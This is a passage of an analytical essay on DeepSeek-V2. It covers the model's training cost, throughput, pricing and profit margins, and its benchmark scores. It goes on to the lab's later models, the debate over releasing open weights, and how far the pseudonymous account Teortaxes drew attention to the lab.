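V2's whole training run cost more than its predecessor's. DeepSeek used about 1.4 million GPU hours to train V2 on 8.1 trillion tokens, and about 0.6 million to train the 67B model on 2 trillion. Lyons's summary, that V2 processed four times the tokens with 40% fewer GPU hours, confuses GPU hours per token with total GPU hours. At $2 per GPU hour, the rate DeepSeek later assumed for V3, V2's main run would have cost about $2.8 million, excluding earlier experiments.

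On a server with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs, V2 generated over 50,000 tokens per second in total for all users, 5.76 times the 67B model's maximum. DeepSeek had converted V2's parameters to 8 bits as well as shrinking the cache, so the gain didn't come from architecture alone. The smaller cache lets a server handle more conversations at once, which raises total output but doesn't make any one answer appear 5.76 times as fast.

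### The price and the margin

DeepSeek charged 1 yuan ($0.14) per million tokens read and 2 yuan ($0.28) per million written for V2. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek-V2 is a Chinese flagship open source Mixture-of-Experts model*, the next cheapest commercial model was Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, at $0.25 and $1.25. Reading two million tokens and writing one million would have cost $1.75 with Haiku, about three times the price with V2.

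The kexue.fm post said V2 was generally a hundred times cheaper than competing services. That was an exaggeration for cheap models like Haiku, which cost 1.8 times as much as V2 for input and 4.5 times as much for output. To be a hundred times as expensive as V2, a competitor would have had to charge $14 for input and $28 for output, more than even Claude Sonnet's $3 and $15 at the end of that year.

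Such a low price might have been a loss-making promotion. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, argued the day after the release that it need not be:

- 50,000 tokens per second × 3,600 seconds = 180 million tokens per hour
- 180 million tokens at $0.28 per million = $50.40 of revenue per hour
- $50.40 − about $15 to run the server in China = $35.40, a gross margin of 70%

They counted only the tokens that the model writes, but this matters less than it seems. V2 could read more than 100,000 tokens per second at half the price per token, so a server that only read would also bring in at least $50.40 an hour.

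The assumption of full load at peak speed matters far more. Patel and Nishball acknowledged that no server is ever perfectly used, but still saw plenty of room for profit. At half the peak, revenue is $25.20 an hour and the margin is 40%. The server breaks even at about 14,900 tokens per second, 30% of the peak. DeepSeek later published figures for its own service, which by then ran larger models, and The Decoder gives the output of one H800 server as 14,800 tokens per second. At V2's price, that would earn $14.92 an hour, just short of the cost. V2 had fewer active parameters and should have been faster, so this comparison is probably too pessimistic, but it shows that output in daily use can be far below the peak.

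The rental price is less of a concern. Fifteen dollars an hour per server is under $2 per GPU. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* reports about $2.85 for the similar H100 at the start of 2024 and $1 to $2 for short rentals by August. Even at $2.85, the margin at peak speed would have been 55%. The estimate leaves out salaries, research and training. It makes it plausible that DeepSeek covered its server costs, but doesn't establish that it earned a 70% margin.

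Chinese competitors, including Alibaba and Zhipu, soon cut their prices, some probably to below cost. At V2's price, DeepSeek's older 67B model, which generated 8,700 tokens per second, would have earned less than $9 an hour on the same server, which cost $15 an hour. A competitor with a similar conventional model would have lost money at that price even at full capacity.

### Weaknesses

V2 was about as good as the best open models of the time and much better than its predecessor, according to scores that DeepSeek published for the base models:

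| Test | DeepSeek 67B | DeepSeek-V2 | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions, English) | 71.3 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 77.6 |
| CMMLU (exam questions, Chinese) | 70.8 | 84.0 | 69.3 | 60.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 45.1 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 63.4 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 80.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 18.7 | 43.6 | 42.2 | 42.5 |

V2's large lead is in Chinese. Patel and Nishball said V2 was better than Llama 3 70B and beat it on GSM8K, but Llama scored higher on GSM8K, both here and among the chat versions. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V2 (MoE-236B, May 2024)* shows the two models tied on its general index and ranks V2 fifth of the 54 models Epoch tracked at the time.

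V2 was weaker than GPT-4 at reasoning, though only slightly in Chinese. On AlignBench, a Chinese test of chat models, V2 scored 7.45 out of 10 for reasoning, against 7.73 for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 7.61 for Baidu's Ernie 4.0. It scored higher than both in the language half of the test.

Running the model was a bigger obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, V2 takes up 472 gigabytes, and DeepSeek's instructions called for eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The company also warned that the public code ran more slowly than its internal version. *On MLA* found one reason the public code was wasteful: it stored full keys and values instead of the compressed latents. These took up at least 3.9 megabytes per token, so the 168 gigabytes left on such a server would hold at most 43,000 tokens, although the model could in principle handle 128,000. In the first months, outsiders who downloaded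 V2 could not easily get the savings that made it cheap.

Red Hat's *A Compressed Summary* reports that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, later added support for MLA, which gave it about 9.6 times as much room for the cache.

Patel and Nishball also mentioned that V2 followed Chinese government censorship. DeepSeek's chat website deleted answers on subjects such as Tiananmen. People who ran the model themselves avoided that filter, but because of its training, V2 still tended to support the Party line. The V2 paper describes filtering the training data to remove "contentious content" tied to particular regional cultures. It also reports that the model did worse on a set of moral questions that DeepSeek associated with American values.

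### Later models

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, that still uses MLA and many small experts. Training it took 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, 4% more than V2, although it has 1.8 times as many active parameters.

The main change to the experts was in load balancing. V3 gives each expert an adjustable bonus that counts when the router picks experts but not when it weights their outputs. After every training step, the bonus falls a little for overloaded experts and rises a little for underused ones. This replaces most of V2's balancing penalties, which could make the model worse. V3 keeps one small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

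MLA was still in use at the end of 2025. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyzes a model built like DeepSeek-V3.2. The model has 256 routed experts, 8 of them active per token, and an MLA cache of 70 kilobytes per token over 61 layers. That is 576 numbers per layer, the same 512 + 64 as in V2. V3.2 adds sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens.

It is unclear whether the newest models, the V4 series of 2026, still use MLA. Willison (2026) covers the size, price and test results of V4-Flash-0731, but not its attention. The model costs $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.27 per million written, almost exactly what V2 cost two years earlier.

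Other labs have borrowed the expert design. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. TMTPost quotes the company as saying that Inkling's mixture of experts mainly follows DeepSeek-V3, including its load balancing. The publication warns that this does not show DeepSeek's technology is better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI keeps its designs secret while DeepSeek publishes its own for anyone to use. Despite the borrowed design, Inkling cost more than leading Chinese open models and scored lower on several tests of reasoning and programming.

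## How far the account drew attention to DeepSeek

There is no record of anyone discovering DeepSeek through Teortaxes. Several English-language writers began writing about the lab in 2024, and nearly all of them could have found it through a paper, a download page or DeepSeek's own posts instead. Teortaxes may still have had an unrecorded influence, since people rarely credit the post that made them click on a link. But the first evidence that anyone paid attention to what the account said about DeepSeek dates from December 2024, when specialists already knew the lab well.

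### Who noticed DeepSeek

Before V2, mostly researchers noticed DeepSeek. *The state of open-source LLMs as of summer 2024* says that groups such as Microsoft Research kept experimenting on DeepSeek Coder while everyone else discussed Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. A researcher who needs an open code model can compare published scores and download the best one from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. After V2's release, Salesforce used it to write training examples for small DeepSeek Coder models, which beat GPT-4 on narrow tasks.

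DeepSeek hardly advertised. The essay counts about 70 posts on its X account by July 2024, all of them announcements or answers to basic questions, and says that the lab's researchers were almost silent online. This is the best argument for Teortaxes's importance, because it left enthusiasts to explain the lab's work. Official posts did reach newsletters, though. In June 2024, AI News' *Gemini launches context caching... or does it?* reported the release of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, citing the lab's X account.

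Silva, Franco and Sehn counted 5,237 online mentions of DeepSeek research up to 11 February 2025. The earliest was on X in January 2024, the month the DeepSeek LLM paper came out. Their data come from Altmetric, which tracks mentions of research publications, so they don't reliably show who was praising DeepSeek Coder in November 2023.

V2 drew a wider audience. The day after its release, the research firm SemiAnalysis published Patel and Nishball's estimate of the model's profit margin. A week after the release, Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI that "Made in China" would become a thing for AI models, as it had for electric cars and drones. He also joked that DeepSeek had hired "inscrutable wizards" who understood CUDA, Nvidia's notoriously difficult programming system. The item links to DeepSeek's paper, GitHub page and Hugging Face page, but does not mention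 Teortaxes.

Clark's joke reached China, where Yu repeated it to Liang in the July 2024 interview. Liang answered that there were no wizards and that the staff were mostly recent graduates and doctoral students. Yu's introduction names Clark, former OpenAI employee Andrew Carr and the chief analyst of SemiAnalysis as Western admirers of V2. Carr had applied V2's training setup to his own models. ChinaTalk published an English translation of the interview in late 2024 and called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch", despite its low profile.

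This evidence doesn't show how Clark or Patel first heard of V2. The links under a newsletter item may not include the writer's original source, and a journalist listing admirers has good reason to prefer named people with job titles to a pseudonymous account. DaseindustriesLtd, who was following closely, wrote that Clark and Patel took note immediately, and that the lab was otherwise ignored "except by scientists and a few crackpots on Twitter". Teortaxes could well be one of the crackpots, but DaseindustriesLtd names none of them in the essay.

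### Traces of the account in 2024

AI News is a good place to look for the account's influence because it surveys X widely, checking 433 accounts by January 2025, according to its *DeepSeek R1* (2025). The tags on its issue about V2's release include Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and the Nvidia researcher Jim Fan, but not Teortaxes. This is almost no evidence that the issue didn't quote the account, because the tags are incomplete. The newsletter's tag page for Teortaxes lists only three issues, the oldest from mid-2025. It omits all the known earlier quotations, which date from May 2024, June 2024 and January 2025.

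The June 2024 quotation isn't about DeepSeek either. AI News summarized it as speculation by Teortaxes that the founding of Safe Superintelligence, a company started by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, would destroy any chance of a binding treaty between the United States and China on advanced AI. The newsletter's editors were therefore reading the account in the weeks around V2, but the only surviving evidence of their interest is this quotation and a joke about Reddit.

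An image in 152334h's *DeepSeek Core Readings* is a more promising lead. The page opens with the image, which is hosted by X, and then lists seven DeepSeek papers. If Teortaxes posted the image and it showed a reading list, at least one technically capable reader would have worked through the papers at the account's suggestion. But 152334h credits nobody, and the image's file name encodes only the upload time, not the uploader. The upload date was 24 June 2024, about a week after the release of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the last model on the list. The connection to Teortaxes is unconfirmed, and 152334h may have known about DeepSeek anyway.

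### The skeptics

The best-known skeptic was Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and worries that the technology could end in catastrophe. According to DaseindustriesLtd, he responded to V2 by asking "This is who we are worried about?" and had been just as dismissive twice before. DaseindustriesLtd, an opponent of his, selected these remarks and left out his reasons.

His writing that spring suggests what some of them may have been. In *AI #63* (2024), the issue for the week of V2's release, Mowshowitz told readers to wait for human evaluations of IBM's new code models, because IBM had supplied only benchmark scores. He also passed on a warning that public tests were becoming too easy and that their questions were leaking into training data. Given the doubts about contamination in DeepSeek Coder, treating DeepSeek's scores the same way would have been reasonable. The issue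 covered IBM's models and one that Microsoft was only planning to train, but it did not cover V2.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was harder to dismiss. DaseindustriesLtd quotes an unnamed writer from the same circle who called it one of the best signs so far that China could compete, "if this benchmark turns out to be good". Someone later pointed out that the model came only 21st on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Google's Gemma 2 9B ranked higher with about a twenty-sixth as many parameters.

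DaseindustriesLtd called this "cope", but the user reports quoted in the essay are a better answer. One programmer found the model better than GPT-4o at coding and close to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. Another agreed that it was very good for serious work but found its prose dry. Arena voters ask about all sorts of things, so a model that specializes in code and writes dry prose could do poorly there and still be excellent at code. V2 itself, which Epoch AI rates level with Llama 3 70B, was too good to dismiss but not at the frontier.

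Mowshowitz later made a partial concession. In *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, from December 2025, he judged that DeepSeek had always been behind the American labs, probably by about eight months. He wrote that this gap was much smaller than earlier estimates but much larger than people were saying in January 2025.

### What was at stake for open weights

The quarrel mattered because people were also arguing about whether companies should be free to publish the weights of powerful models. *AI #63* has a section headed "Open Weights Are Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This". One of Mowshowitz's reasons is that anyone with a model's weights can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. Another is that releasing a model openly in America also releases it in China, which gives American technology to Chinese firms.

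Mowshowitz did consider a possible fix, a Chinese training method called Sophon, which is meant to make it hard for later training to teach a model certain unwanted abilities. He liked the idea but noted that the researchers had tried it only on a small model, and that a developer can block only the dangers it has thought of. Blocking the easiest misuses could also make safety testing less informative. Testers normally infer that a model that can't manage the easy ones can't manage harder ones either, and that inference fails if somebody has blocked the easy ones on purpose.

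V2 weakened the argument that releasing open models hands technology to China. If a Chinese lab was already publishing models about as good as Meta's and explaining how it built them, a ban on Western releases would keep less from Chinese firms. DaseindustriesLtd thought DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had undermined the safety argument too. In late 2023, people had seriously discussed whether open weights at roughly the level of GPT-4 would be an intolerable risk. By July 2024, anyone could download a model about that good at code.

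A commenter on the essay suggested that this might change minds, because a group can more easily defend releasing a strong model after another group has done so and nothing much has happened. The commenter's example was Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which had 405 billion parameters and was not yet released. Supporters of releasing it could now tell nervous colleagues that better coding models than GPT-4 were already on Hugging Face.

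At least one Western company reasoned this way. The essay quotes Google's Gemma 2 report, which says the release would have "a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger and more powerful open models already existed. However, the quoted passage doesn't mention DeepSeek, and Llama 3 70B would have supported Google's argument just as well.

The safety version of the argument is weaker than the technology version. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had been out for only about a month, and few people had the hardware to run it themselves, so the lack of a disaster was weak evidence about the long-term risk. V2 and its coding version also made it less useful to withhold a Western model of similar strength, but they didn't weaken the case for withholding a much stronger one. DaseindustriesLtd thought DeepSeek would probably be "a blip on the radar of history" and didn't expect the two models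 to change much, since Western companies' advantage in computing was growing.

There is no known evidence that V2 changed any policy in 2024. Some of its supporters may not have wanted policymakers to notice it. DaseindustriesLtd was reluctant to write about DeepSeek in public, for fear of contributing to sanctions against the lab.

### January 2025 as a check

Some people outside the field knew of DeepSeek before it released R1, its reasoning model, in January 2025. Blaze News' *China's DeepSeek Coder* introduced DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to a general American audience and mentioned that the company's earlier chat model had attracted attention in the AI world. But the reaction to R1 shows that few people outside that world had been paying attention.

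DeepSeek announced R1 on 20 January. AI News, which is written for people in the field, said the lab was "already well known for their papers". A week later, the lab's app was by then at the top of the American iPhone download chart, but Fortune (2025) was still answering the question "What exactly is DeepSeek?" for its readers.

Surface Area's *DeepSeek Flew Under the Radar* reconstructs the days in between. A few technology and business outlets covered the announcement, and people on X began to argue about it. By 22 January, those who had tried the model mostly agreed that it was good. That day Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcaster, asked on X whether anyone was changing how they valued AI companies. X users then discussed how much DeepSeek had really spent, who had built the model and how. Markets still did not react on Thursday or Friday. On Monday the major media began covering the story,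 and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value.

A week of argument among many AI experts on X, with a Bloomberg journalist taking part, did not move investors, so Teortaxes, a single pseudonymous account, is unlikely to have brought DeepSeek to the wider public's attention in 2023 or 2024. Any influence the account had then would have been on specialists, who also had access to the papers and the models.

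R1 also gave the policy dispute a much larger audience. On 27 January, Clark's *Import AI 397* (2025) was headlined "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed", a far stronger conclusion than he had drawn from V2. Mowshowitz did not change his mind about open weights, and his first long post on R1, *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025), reused the heading that called them unsafe. He later wrote that politicians mostly concluded that America had to race or lose to China.

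### The account's later standing

By then Mowshowitz was using Teortaxes as a source, and had quoted the account at length in his December 2024 post on V3. In the R1 post he accepted its claim that DeepSeek could easily add missing features, such as letting the model call outside software, and had not done so mainly because it was short of computing power. He also quoted its judgment that OpenAI's o1 was "clearly substantially ahead" of R1, and its advice that DeepSeek's founder needed 1,000 more engineers. AI News listed Teortaxes first among three people discussing how DeepSeek had trained R1.

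This standing doesn't show that the account was influential in 2023. Once DeepSeek became important, anyone who had followed it for a long time became worth consulting, so the account may have gained more attention from the lab's rise than it brought to the lab. Its willingness to criticize DeepSeek probably also helped its standing, since a fan who sometimes says a rival's model is better is more useful to a skeptic than one who never does.

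The clearest case of Teortaxes directing someone's attention comes from December 2025, when Mowshowitz wrote that he read the DeepSeek-V3.2 paper after Teortaxes "threatened to bully" him if he did not. Mowshowitz had asked his readers for their experiences with the model and received almost no replies. The only strong praise he found was in an exchange between two other users and Teortaxes, whom he called a "perennial" advocate of DeepSeek.

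Even then, Mowshowitz took notice of the account more than he agreed with it. Teortaxes called V3.2 a frontier model except at coding and agentic tasks (jobs that a model carries out over many steps). Mowshowitz concluded that it was cheap and good at mathematics but not a frontier model. He was also angry that the paper contained nothing about safety testing, even though nobody could take the release back. Teortaxes saw the openness itself as the achievement and predicted that DeepSeek would not be the first to reach AGI but would probably be the first "to make it open source".
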